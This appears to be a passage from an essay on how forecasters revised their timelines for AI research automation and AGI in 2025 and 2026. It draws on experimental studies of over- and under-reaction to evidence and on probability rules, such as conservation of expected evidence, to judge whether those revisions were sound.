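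Greenblatt raised his forecast in February and March. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. A footnote gives a more exact figure of perhaps 26%, which implies a likelihood ratio of two. The increase almost exactly cancelled the cut he had made the previous August, and returned him roughly to where he had been fourteen months earlier, when o3 was new.

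Greenblatt's main reason was how well AI did on large programming projects that are easy to check. When he gave AI agents two projects that would take people between three and thirty years, they completed what looked like three to twelve months' worth of work with little help. The agents could write their own tests and keep improving the program until it passed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. Greenblatt had realised that easy checking helps both when a company trains a model and when the model is working.

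He identified a mistake in his earlier forecasts, which had put the time horizon on such projects at about four times that on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be about twenty times as long. But he had also seen evidence for longer timelines. AI's judgement was still poor and was improving more slowly than its other abilities. On a hard AI research problem, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them. Since AI research depends heavily on such choices, it makes sense that he raised his probability only to where it had been in early 2025.

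Wiblin gave a similar account in July. His timeline had shortened by about a year, partly because useful agents had arrived a year or so earlier than he expected. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it. AI still ran real businesses badly, which was the one development that pushed him towards longer timelines. An AI manager had opened a café in Stockholm, hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but in two months it had spent $16,000 of its $18,000.

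### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

The largest revisions came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027. Previously, even Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group now also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

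This was a response to new but uncertain evidence. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure to which their model had given such a low probability. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives only 1.2. Outsiders cannot easily judge which figure is closer to the truth, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found especially informative.

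The forecasters then converted the estimate into a date in several ways. Extending recent trends linearly or exponentially gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. This method is risky when a model's predictions have just been badly wrong, because the remaining runs come from its most extreme settings. When the group published, it was looking for flaws in the model and had not reached firm conclusions.

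Other forecasters also revised their expectations, some by less. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's report, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, saw strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI able to replace AI researchers would arrive in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were going too far, while others were making changes they should have made months earlier, when AI companies first described how fast they were moving. A forecaster who had ignored the companies' earlier reports might need a large update even if METR's estimate was weak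 evidence by itself.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey allows a fairer test than famous predictions, because everyone answered the same questions about the same date. These were the median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the outcomes, as Epoch AI reports them:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
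| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. But revenue also grew almost fivefold, while many of the respondents who explained their forecasts had expected it to double or triple. OpenAI also raised to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Respondents had given this only a 30% chance.

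Cotra came third out of the 421. Although she submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, she overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, so the new method was a surprise mainly in mathematics.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as people with longer timelines, so their disagreement was not mainly about benchmarks. Some people have long timelines because they think high scores will translate poorly into real work, and scores rising as predicted does not change their minds. The 2025 results therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one between short and long timelines.

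### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 were more often too low. Todd used questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025, to compare AI experts, superforecasters and the public. All three groups underestimated progress, experts by the least. Most panel members expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

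Todd expected faster progress than most, but he made some of the same errors. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September. He blamed two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. He had also treated a benchmark gain from 10% to 12% as equal to one from 2% to 4%, although doubling a low score often represents as much progress as a later doubling.

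Forecasts about mathematics were much further off. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. He had himself given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

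Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also covered ten practical tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August, with help from two AI models, she reviewed these forecasts for Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had completed a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and it clearly could not organise a wedding. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks by producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, although it might not have been able to write the paper.

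Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. By mid-August, AI had completed about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, close to the four easier tasks and one harder task she had expected by December. But she did not automatically raise her probability that AI would take over AI research. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

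Both reviews came before the end of the year, which makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. A forecast of 32% for December is already wrong if a model scores 94% in September, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue might turn out to be too high. This bias cannot explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath, but the final results for 2026 will probably look more balanced.

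### Was 2025 an over-correction?

It was reasonable for Greenblatt to lengthen his timelines somewhat. Part of his 25% came from the possibility that reinforcement learning would produce a burst of progress in 2025, and he had to lower that part when no burst had come by August. People who had never expected one had much less reason to lengthen their timelines. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was on the existing trend, even though the public thought it had flopped.

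Greenblatt's expected doubling time of 170 days is harder to defend, since the doubling time that year had been 135 days. He assumed progress would slow towards its historical average, much as Todd did when he chose a figure midway between two trends. That is sensible when it is unclear which trend will last, and it would have worked well if o3 had been a one-off jump. By early 2026, after METR had tested newer models and revised its tasks, Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months, or 106 days. At that pace, reaching month-long tasks would take two and a half years instead of the four he had allowed. He could not have known this in August, and his update looks fair, or at most slightly too large.

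Wider opinion is a better example of over-correction. Many people believed agents needed a major new design, even though measured trends showed no slowdown in late 2025. They treated one method's current weaknesses as permanent and allowed too little for further scaling. Greenblatt's remark about a trend-breaking breakthrough was more cautious, because it concerned only automation before 2028, but it has proved less accurate than his probabilities. Progress then sped up without any publicly known new method, probably mostly because AI helped with the research.

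## Why do people react too much to some breakthroughs and too little to others?

Many people lengthened their timelines too far in 2025 and then expected too little of 2026. Psychologists and economists have produced both kinds of error in the laboratory, where they can calculate the correct answer. Their experiments suggest that people notice which conclusion a piece of evidence supports but give too little weight to how strongly it supports it.

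### The urn experiments

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how people decide whether a surprising event marks a lasting change. In their opening examples, Xerox overreacted by moving resources into an X-ray method of making computer chips that never took over, and the bicycle maker Schwinn underreacted by dismissing mountain bikes as a fad. Massey and Wu built a simple version of the problem to find out when each mistake is more likely.

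Forty people at the University of Chicago each played 18 rounds of a game. In each round, a computer drew ten balls, one at a time, from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the computer would switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each draw, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate answers.

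Massey and Wu varied how much the urns differed and how often the computer switched between them. The red urn was 60%, 75% or 90% red, and the blue urn had the same percentage of blue. The chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Both numbers stayed on the screen, so participants had all the information they needed to work out the right answer.

To see how much these numbers matter, suppose the first two balls are both blue. For two of the twelve conditions, the table shows the probability that each history occurs and produces those two balls.

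| History | 60/40 urns, 5% chance of switching | 90/10 urns, 20% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | 0.144 | 0.006 |
| Switch before the second ball | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Switch before the first ball | 0.018 | 0.162 |
| **Probability of a switch, given two blue balls** | **17%** | **96%** |

The same two balls are weak evidence in one condition and nearly conclusive in the other. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, imagine someone who answers 60% in both cases. That person greatly over-reacts in the first and under-reacts in the second. (They give the second answer as 92%, but that is the figure for a 10% chance of switching.)

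Massey and Wu call this tendency system neglect. People respond mainly to the signal, here the coloured balls, and too little to how reliable the system's signals are and how often the system changes. Massey and Wu therefore predict that people will lean towards over-reaction when change is rare and signals are noisy, and towards under-reaction when change is common and signals are precise. This prediction is relative, so it would hold even if people under-reacted everywhere, as long as they did so most when change was common and signals were precise.

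That is close to what happened in the first experiment. People changed their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. With the most precise signals and the most frequent switches, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points, but they raised it by only 12. In the noisiest and most stable condition, they raised it by two points instead of about six. The shortfall was larger in the precise condition, as predicted, but people made a smaller fraction of the correct change in the noisy one, so these two results only weakly support the hypothesis.

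The other two experiments support it more clearly. In one, Massey and Wu chose the sequences of balls so that the correct final answer was nearly the same in every condition. Some sequences looked like a switch but came from a noisy, stable system. Others looked less like a switch but came from a precise, unstable system. People's answers tended to be too high in the first case and too low in the second. Of the 32 participants, 29 mostly followed the predicted pattern.

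In the last experiment, 50 students bet on the colour of the next ball. They should have bet on blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the noisiest, most stable condition, they first bet on blue when the correct probability of a switch was 11% on average. In the most precise, least stable condition, they waited until it was 90%.

These students also changed their bets 42% more often than they should have, whereas people who stated probabilities mostly adjusted them too little. Massey and Wu suggest that someone giving a number starts from their last answer and adjusts it too little, while a bet can only stay the same or flip. If that is right, a commentator who has to say whether AGI is near or far might overreact to news that a forecaster with a full probability distribution underreacts to.

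### Does experience help?

In the original experiments, the conditions changed from round to round, which may have made learning hard. Li and colleagues kept each of 240 students in a single condition for 20 rounds and told them after every round whether and when the switch had occurred.

Experience helped only modestly. In the last four rounds, 40 of 48 comparisons between conditions still went in the direction that system neglect predicts. Students improved mostly in the conditions with precise signals. They learned more where feedback was consistent, meaning that a strategy that would have worked well in one round would also have worked well in the others. In the noisier conditions, the best strategy for one round could lose money in the next.

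AI forecasters have much worse conditions for learning. They see a major new method every few years, not twenty in an hour, and may wait a decade to find out whether they reacted correctly. Li and colleagues expect feedback outside the laboratory to be delayed and ambiguous. One remedy they suggest is a waiting period before reacting to signs of change. That would have helped anyone who mistook the brief burst of progress around Mythos for a lasting speed-up.

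*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2025) found the same pattern when 30 people did the urn task in a brain scanner, with two further groups of 30 as controls. People again over-reacted to noisy signals in stable systems and under-reacted to precise signals in unstable ones. Activity in one brain network reflected how sensitive a person was to the reliability of the signals, and activity in another region reflected their sensitivity to how often switches occurred. This suggests that the two kinds of neglect are partly separate, so a person might judge a benchmark's reliability well and still misjudge how often the field changes course.

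The scans do not establish why people behave this way. Reviewers for the journal eLife pointed out that other mechanisms could produce the same answers. For example, participants might drift towards the average of the conditions they see during the experiment.

### Weak and strong evidence

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) removed the possibility of a switch and varied only the strength of the evidence. A computer picked one of two decks of cards at random and showed the participant the suit of one card from that deck. If spades made up 55% of one deck and 45% of the other, a spade meant a 55% chance that the computer had picked the first deck. The study had 500 participants and used 16 strengths of evidence, for which this chance ranged from just over 50% to about 95%.

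Nearly everyone changed their estimate in the right direction, but the size of the change depended too little on the strength of the card. On average, people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as they were. They over-reacted to cards that were less than about 64% accurate and under-reacted to more accurate ones. In a follow-up with another 500 people, the threshold was about 68%. Earlier experiments had mostly found under-reaction, probably because almost none had used evidence that was less than 60% accurate.

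An accuracy of 64% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Augenblick and colleagues measure strength as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, S, and find that this curve fits the average response:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The next table uses the curve to show how a 20% probability of AGI by some date would change if someone reacted to AI news as participants reacted to cards.

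| True likelihood ratio | Perceived likelihood ratio | Correct new probability | Their new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 71.4% | 56.8% |

Over-reacting to one weak piece of evidence throws an estimate off by less than a percentage point, while under-reacting to one very strong piece throws it off by almost fifteen. Over-reacting to weak evidence matters more when there is a lot of it. Ten independent items with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, all pointing the same way, should raise a 20% probability to 39%, but someone who slightly overrates each of them ends up at 52%.

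The calculation assumes that people take in the items one at a time. Augenblick and colleagues found that people reacted less to several cards shown together than to a single card of the same total strength. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had found this in 1992, and Massey and Wu, who built on their work, give the example of a coin biased to land either heads or tails 70% of the time. Getting 32 heads in 60 tosses is stronger evidence of a bias towards heads than getting four in five, though it looks weaker. The likelihood ratio depends on how many more heads there are than tails, and it is about 30 for the 60 tosses and 13 for the five. Similarly, a long record of moderately good results can look like weaker evidence than a spectacular demonstration even when it is stronger.

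The pattern holds even when people don't have to do arithmetic. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans how a scored or missed shot changed a team's chance of winning, and compared their answers with estimates from past games. Fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times as much weight as the estimates did, and last-quarter shots less than two thirds as much.

Betting and financial markets behaved similarly. The study covered about 260,000 sporting events and more than twenty years of S&P 500 options. It compared how much the probabilities implied by prices moved with how much uncertainty fell, two amounts that should match on average. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news carried little information, and too little near the end, starting about ten days before expiry for options. Market prices can be wrong for other reasons, so this evidence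 is less direct than the experiments, but it suggests that having money at stake does not remove the problem.

### From urns and cards to AI news

None of these studies used news about AI. If people treat AI news as they treat cards and coloured balls, they will tend to shift their timelines too much after a single demonstration and too little after a strong accumulated record. Some of the history fits this pattern. In 1958 the perceptron had learned one simple task and had no track record, yet newspapers reported that it would lead to machines that walk and talk. By the summer of 2022, language models had improved for years across many tests, but the average date in AI Impacts' surveys had moved by only one year since 2016.

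Such examples are easy to find in hindsight. Predicting the direction of an error in advance requires estimating how reliable the evidence is and how often real change occurs. AI does not clearly belong in either of the extreme conditions. Its leading methods change every few years, which makes it unstable compared with most technologies, but new methods that greatly change the date of AGI may still be rare. One benchmark score is a noisy signal, especially if the company trained on similar problems, while improvement on many independent tests is a precise one.

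Augenblick and colleagues set out four conditions for their theory to apply: people notice the evidence, know which way it points, form a reasonable estimate of its strength and realise that the estimate is imperfect. The second condition is often not met with AI news. For example, Cotra and some of her readers disagreed about whether DeepMind's 2022 finding on training data should lengthen or shorten timelines. People who are unsure of the direction tend to react too little, even to weak evidence. The third condition may also not be met if companies publicise their best demonstrations and say little about their failures. People might then over-react to strong evidence as well as weak.

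More basically, participants in the urn and card experiments could work out exactly how strong the evidence was, which nobody can do for o3 or GPT-5. Augenblick and colleagues favour the explanation that people have only a rough sense of a signal's strength and sensibly pull their guess towards a middling value. This produces errors on average compared with someone who knows the true strength, but it may be the best a person can do with a rough estimate. Some apparent over-reaction to AI news may therefore be a fair response to the available evidence. Todd's forecasts, which fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, may have been a reasonable compromise that turned out to be too cautious.

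Whether people react too much or too little may also depend on whether they are working out what has happened or predicting what will happen. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) had people do both with the same information. Participants under-reacted when inferring the hidden state of the world but over-reacted when revising forecasts of future outcomes. An AI timeline involves both tasks, since a forecaster has to judge whether progress has sped up and then what this implies for a date. A forecaster could be too slow to accept that the trend has changed and still move the date too far once they do. The model of limited attention in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts over-reaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, and forecasting AGI is certainly complex.

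These studies offer little evidence on whether self-interest causes bad forecasts about AI, though people often blame it. Massey and Wu suggest two explanations of this kind but did not test them. A company that profits from the existing order might be slower to see a change than one that would profit from the change, and the cost of switching strategy might also slow people down.

The evidence about which news people seek out is somewhat better. In a March 2023 version of their paper, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before guessing which deck the cards came from. Participants bought too many cards that gave weak evidence and too few that gave strong evidence. Someone who follows every product launch but never reads a careful evaluation may be making the same mistake, although buying cards is very different from choosing what to read.

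### Do small, frequent updates work?

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. Less accurate forecasters tended either to repeat their first answer or to make occasional large changes.

There is a good case for updating AI timelines often, since forecasters who updated often also looked at more information and improved over time. The case for small updates is weaker. Forecasters who made small updates did better because their initial forecasts were better, so their small updates may partly reflect having less to correct. Updating in small steps will not make a forecaster accurate if their initial forecast is far off.

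The habit could make people under-react badly when a large change is real. Suppose someone at 20% sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of five. They should go to 56% immediately. If they never move more than three points a week, they will need twelve weeks to get there, and more news may have arrived by then.

Strong evidence tends to arrive in pieces, so people who update often usually have less need for large revisions. Someone who revised their forecast after o1 had less to revise when OpenAI announced o3. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress in November 2026 gave outsiders a lot of new information at once. If the AI Futures Project was right to infer a speed-up that its own model had rated very unlikely, a small revision would have been a mistake. Forecasters had good reason to revise less because METR's figure was uncertain, but not because they prefer small revisions in general.

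## What does probability theory require when a breakthrough arrives?

One way to check a revision is to ask what the forecaster expected beforehand. A forecaster who expected a breakthrough should already have allowed for it in their timeline, so its arrival should not change that timeline much.

Probability theory makes this exact. Either some breakthrough happens or it doesn't, and AGI by 2035 is possible in both cases, so the total chance of AGI is the sum of two parts:

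P(AGI) = P(breakthrough) × P(AGI if breakthrough) + P(no breakthrough) × P(AGI if no breakthrough)

The right-hand side is the average of the two estimates the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Today's estimate has to equal that average. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and statisticians know it as the law of total expectation. A forecaster who expects future evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

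### Breakthroughs that people expected

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and is 90% sure that a major new method will appear by the end of 2027. The method's arrival would raise their AGI estimate most if they thought AGI by 2035 was impossible without it. The whole 20% would then fall within the 90% of cases in which the method appears, so its arrival would raise their estimate to 20/90, or about 22%. That is the highest it could go, and it would have to fall to zero if the method didn't appear. If the method's arrival would raise their estimate only to 21%, its failure to appear would have to lower the estimate to 11%.

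The limit depends on how likely the forecaster thought the breakthrough was:

| Chance given to the breakthrough | Highest possible estimate if it arrives | Estimate if it doesn't arrive, for someone who would go to 22% if it did |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 2% |
| 50% | 40% | 18% |
| 30% | 67% | 19% |

For the forecaster who gave the breakthrough a 90% chance, its likelihood ratio is at most 1.14. A ratio of two, which would take them from 20% to 33%, is possible only for someone who gave the breakthrough a 60% chance or less. So an event that someone confidently expected can't justify a large rise. A surprising event doesn't necessarily justify one either, because it may be just as unlikely whether AGI is near or far.

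How far an estimate should move depends heavily on exactly what the forecaster expected. Someone may be 90% sure of a major new method by the end of 2027 but only 30% sure of one by the end of 2025. If it arrives in 2025, they have learned that it came early, and their estimate could rise as high as 67%. Their estimate could also rise if the method turns out cheaper or more general than expected. People who say their forecast already accounted for a breakthrough have often predicted the right kind of event but the wrong date or size.

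The rule also requires the estimate to fall when a possible breakthrough doesn't arrive. When the burst of progress that Greenblatt had thought possible for 2025 failed to come, he lowered his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. If he had given the burst a 30% chance, and its absence were his only reason for the change, he should have raised his estimate to about 48% had the burst come. When a breakthrough has no clear deadline, the estimate should fall a little with each month that passes without the breakthrough.

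Greenblatt also considered the argument that steady progress was a reason for shorter timelines because it made a stall less likely. A forecaster can consistently shorten their timeline after either a burst or steady progress, provided that a stall would lengthen it. For example, suppose they put the probability of AI by a given date at 20%, and expect a burst with 20% probability, steady progress with 60% and a stall with 20%. They could plan to update to 30% after a burst, 21% after steady progress and 7% after a stall, because the average of these, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 20%. Someone who would shorten their timeline in all three cases is making a mistake that Yudkowsky illustrates with seventeenth-century witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, complained that their accusers took both fear and calm as proof of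 guilt.

### Revisions in a predictable direction

Although the average is fixed, a forecaster can often predict which way their estimate will move. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today is 42%:

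0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Expectations will probably rise from 42% to 50%. This is consistent with probability theory because the possible fall, from 42% to 10%, is four times as large and a quarter as likely, so the average change is zero.

Timelines can behave the same way. Suppose progress has a 20% chance of stalling before 2028, and AGI by 2035 has a 25% chance if progress continues until then and no chance if it stalls. The estimate today is 20%, and it will probably be 25% in 2028, even though the forecaster thinks AGI by 2035 is unlikely. In an everyday example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the chance that someone will have a car accident today rises as a planned drive approaches without being cancelled, then falls during the drive. A forecaster whose timeline keeps getting shorter may therefore be reasoning well.

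Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for a claim will ever double. If the chance were higher, those cases alone would push the average of their possible future probabilities above today's figure, and the other cases couldn't offset them because probabilities can't be negative. By the same reasoning, the chance of a tenfold rise is at most 10%. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 40%, and at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 80%. Someone at 1% should be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 10%.

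Carlsmith thinks he broke this rule himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems are built, and he realised that he would be much more worried than that if he were facing one. He soon more than doubled his estimate, and he attributes the change mostly to his earlier mistake, not to new evidence.

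His explanation is that events feel unreal from a distance. In the example above, someone might say in advance that a frighteningly capable model would raise their estimate only to 20%, which implies an estimate of 18% today. Then the model arrives, as they expected, and they raise their estimate to 50%. Something similar may explain part of the 13-year shift in AI researchers' forecasts in 2023, since they had known about large language models for years.

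To avoid this, a forecaster can try to imagine the breakthrough in detail and ask what they would believe on the day it arrives. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self more, because that self will have seen more evidence. But he allows for exceptions, such as someone afraid of flying who knows that a crash will feel likely once they are on board. Knowing this gives them no reason to think a crash is likely now.

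He also warns against defending an old estimate for the sake of consistency. Suppose a forecaster said 20% when they were 90% sure a breakthrough would come, and they now say 40% because it has. These three numbers can't all be right, but the arithmetic doesn't show which one is wrong. If the 20% was careless, they should correct it.

### Does someone change their mind too much?

Each of a forecaster's revisions can look reasonable even if together they swing back and forth too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses conservation of expected evidence to test for this. The test uses only the sequence of probabilities, so it can be run without knowing what news led to the revisions.

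They measure movement by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If someone updates correctly, their expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. The reason is that when a probability changes from p to q, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty simplifies:

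(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero.

For example, the chance that two tossed coins will both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the total movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

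The total movement of a forecast that starts at 30% should therefore average 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 by the time the answer is known. Suppose a forecaster goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again. Each swing adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.27, and the forecaster is slightly less certain than at the start. Learning the answer will add another 0.24 on average.

That much movement doesn't show that the updating was wrong, because 0.21 is only an average and many sound forecasts will exceed it. Augenblick and Rabin derive a cautious limit that holds for any kind of news. A forecast that starts at 30% would need movement of about 2.5, or 28 of these swings, before anyone could reject with 95% confidence the hypothesis that it was updated correctly.

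The limit on large rises gives a stricter answer for this pattern. The chance of going from 30% to 60% is at most one half. The chance of then falling back to 30% is at most four sevenths, because the probability that the event won't happen has to rise from 40% to 70%. The chance of all three swings (up, down and up again) is therefore at most one in seven, and the chance of five is at most about 4%. But this test is fair only if someone chose the pattern in advance, since almost any history contains something unlikely.

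Too little movement is even harder to detect in one person's record. Someone might start at 50% for AGI by 2035 and lower the figure by half a percentage point a month for 100 months, until the deadline passes without AGI. Their total movement would be 0.0025, a hundredth of the average for that starting point. They may have done nothing wrong, because each month there was a small chance of news that would have raised the estimate sharply.

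The test is more useful with many people and many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 forecasters who had estimated the chances of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Forecasters whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half. In a simple simulation, an excess of this size appears if people treat a likelihood ratio of two as about 2.3, or if they forget a small part of what they already knew each time they update. The forecasters earned nothing for accuracy, which may have made some of them careless.

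Very few AI forecasters have published a series of probabilities for the same event and date. Greenblatt's estimate for the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% and then to about 26%, a total movement of 0.022. Although he ended up roughly where he began, that is only about an eighth of the average total for a forecast that starts at 25%, which is 0.19. Cotra's change from 50% to 60% for transformative AI by 2050 is uninformative, because when p is 50%, the term 2p − 1 in the formula is zero, so movement equals the fall in uncertainty whatever the next estimate is.

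A proper test of AI forecasters would need many more questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the standard version of their test only when total movement is at least 3. Forecasts that start at 25% would reach this after about 16 settled questions. But one piece of AI news can affect most of the questions at once, so 16 of them might contain much less information than 16 unrelated ones.

Most published AI forecasts are dates, and the test does not work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however volatile, can be very likely under some set of beliefs, so judging whether a forecast has moved too much requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. A five-year shift in someone's expected date for AGI may be large if they were sure of the decade, but very small if their distribution covered two centuries.

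The rule that today's estimate should equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates doesn't hold for medians, which most forecasters quote. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and will learn tomorrow which is right. Their median today is 2030. Tomorrow it will be either 2030 or 2060, and the probability-weighted average of those is 2042. So swings in Metaculus's median date for AGI, or in the AI Futures Project's medians, can't show by themselves that anyone updated badly.

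### When forecasters learn a trend slowly

AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress and then revised their forecasts toward faster progress. Such a record can look irrational in hindsight, because the next revision seems easy to predict. Economists have found the same pattern in professional forecasts of interest rates. Between 1981 and 2019, forecasters overestimated the rate on short-term US government debt one year ahead by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and errors tended to be followed by errors in the same direction.

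*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2022) shows that people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly can make these errors for decades. The paper's simulated forecasters had to work out from real data how much of each change in interest rates would last. In 1951, after a long period of stable rates, they sensibly gave little weight to large lasting changes. Rates then rose and fell much further than anyone had seen before, and the simulated forecasters made the same kinds of errors as the real ones. Quarterly changes contain so little information about the long run that forecasters can still be far from the truth after 70 years of learning.

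This does not contradict conservation of expected evidence, because the revisions are predictable only to someone who already knows the answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress has permanently sped up. If it has, a new measurement has a 70% chance of looking fast, and if it hasn't, a 30% chance. The forecaster goes up to 37% after a fast measurement and down to 10% after a slow one. Weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each result is, these average to 20%. But someone who knows that progress really has sped up expects the forecaster to rise to 29% on average, and to keep rising after that.

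In Farmer and colleagues' simulations, forecasters who began by expecting interest-rate changes to fade too quickly under-reacted to news, while those who began by expecting them to fade too slowly over-reacted. Forecasters whose initial beliefs were centred on the truth made neither error. A run of forecasts that were all too low is therefore good evidence that the forecasters' starting point was too low, but weaker evidence that they handled the news badly.

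How far this excuses AI forecasters depends on what they were trying to learn. Farmer and colleagues note that people learn quickly when a pattern repeats regularly or when disturbances die away fast. A forecaster can tell within a year or two whether METR's time horizon is doubling faster than before, so it is hard to justify using the old rate for much longer. Learning whether the trend will continue to AGI is much more like learning how interest rates behave in the long run. A forecaster might reasonably take many years to do it and make many revisions in the same direction along the way.

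People can also learn from their own forecasting errors. Someone who has had to shorten their timeline after each of the last five major releases has evidence that they underestimate the pace of AI progress, and should shorten their timeline by more than the latest release alone would justify.

### Breakthroughs that nobody had thought of

All these calculations require the forecaster to have given the breakthrough some probability in advance. But some breakthroughs are things no one had considered, as fission would have been for a forecaster in 1930.

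The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 keeping some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, the claim that the truth is something nobody has proposed yet. A forecaster might give 30% to the claim that existing methods will lead to AGI with enough scaling, 50% to the claim that AGI also needs models that learn on the job, and 20% to everything else. Respondents in Müller and Bostrom's poll who ticked methods that nobody yet knew about did something similar.

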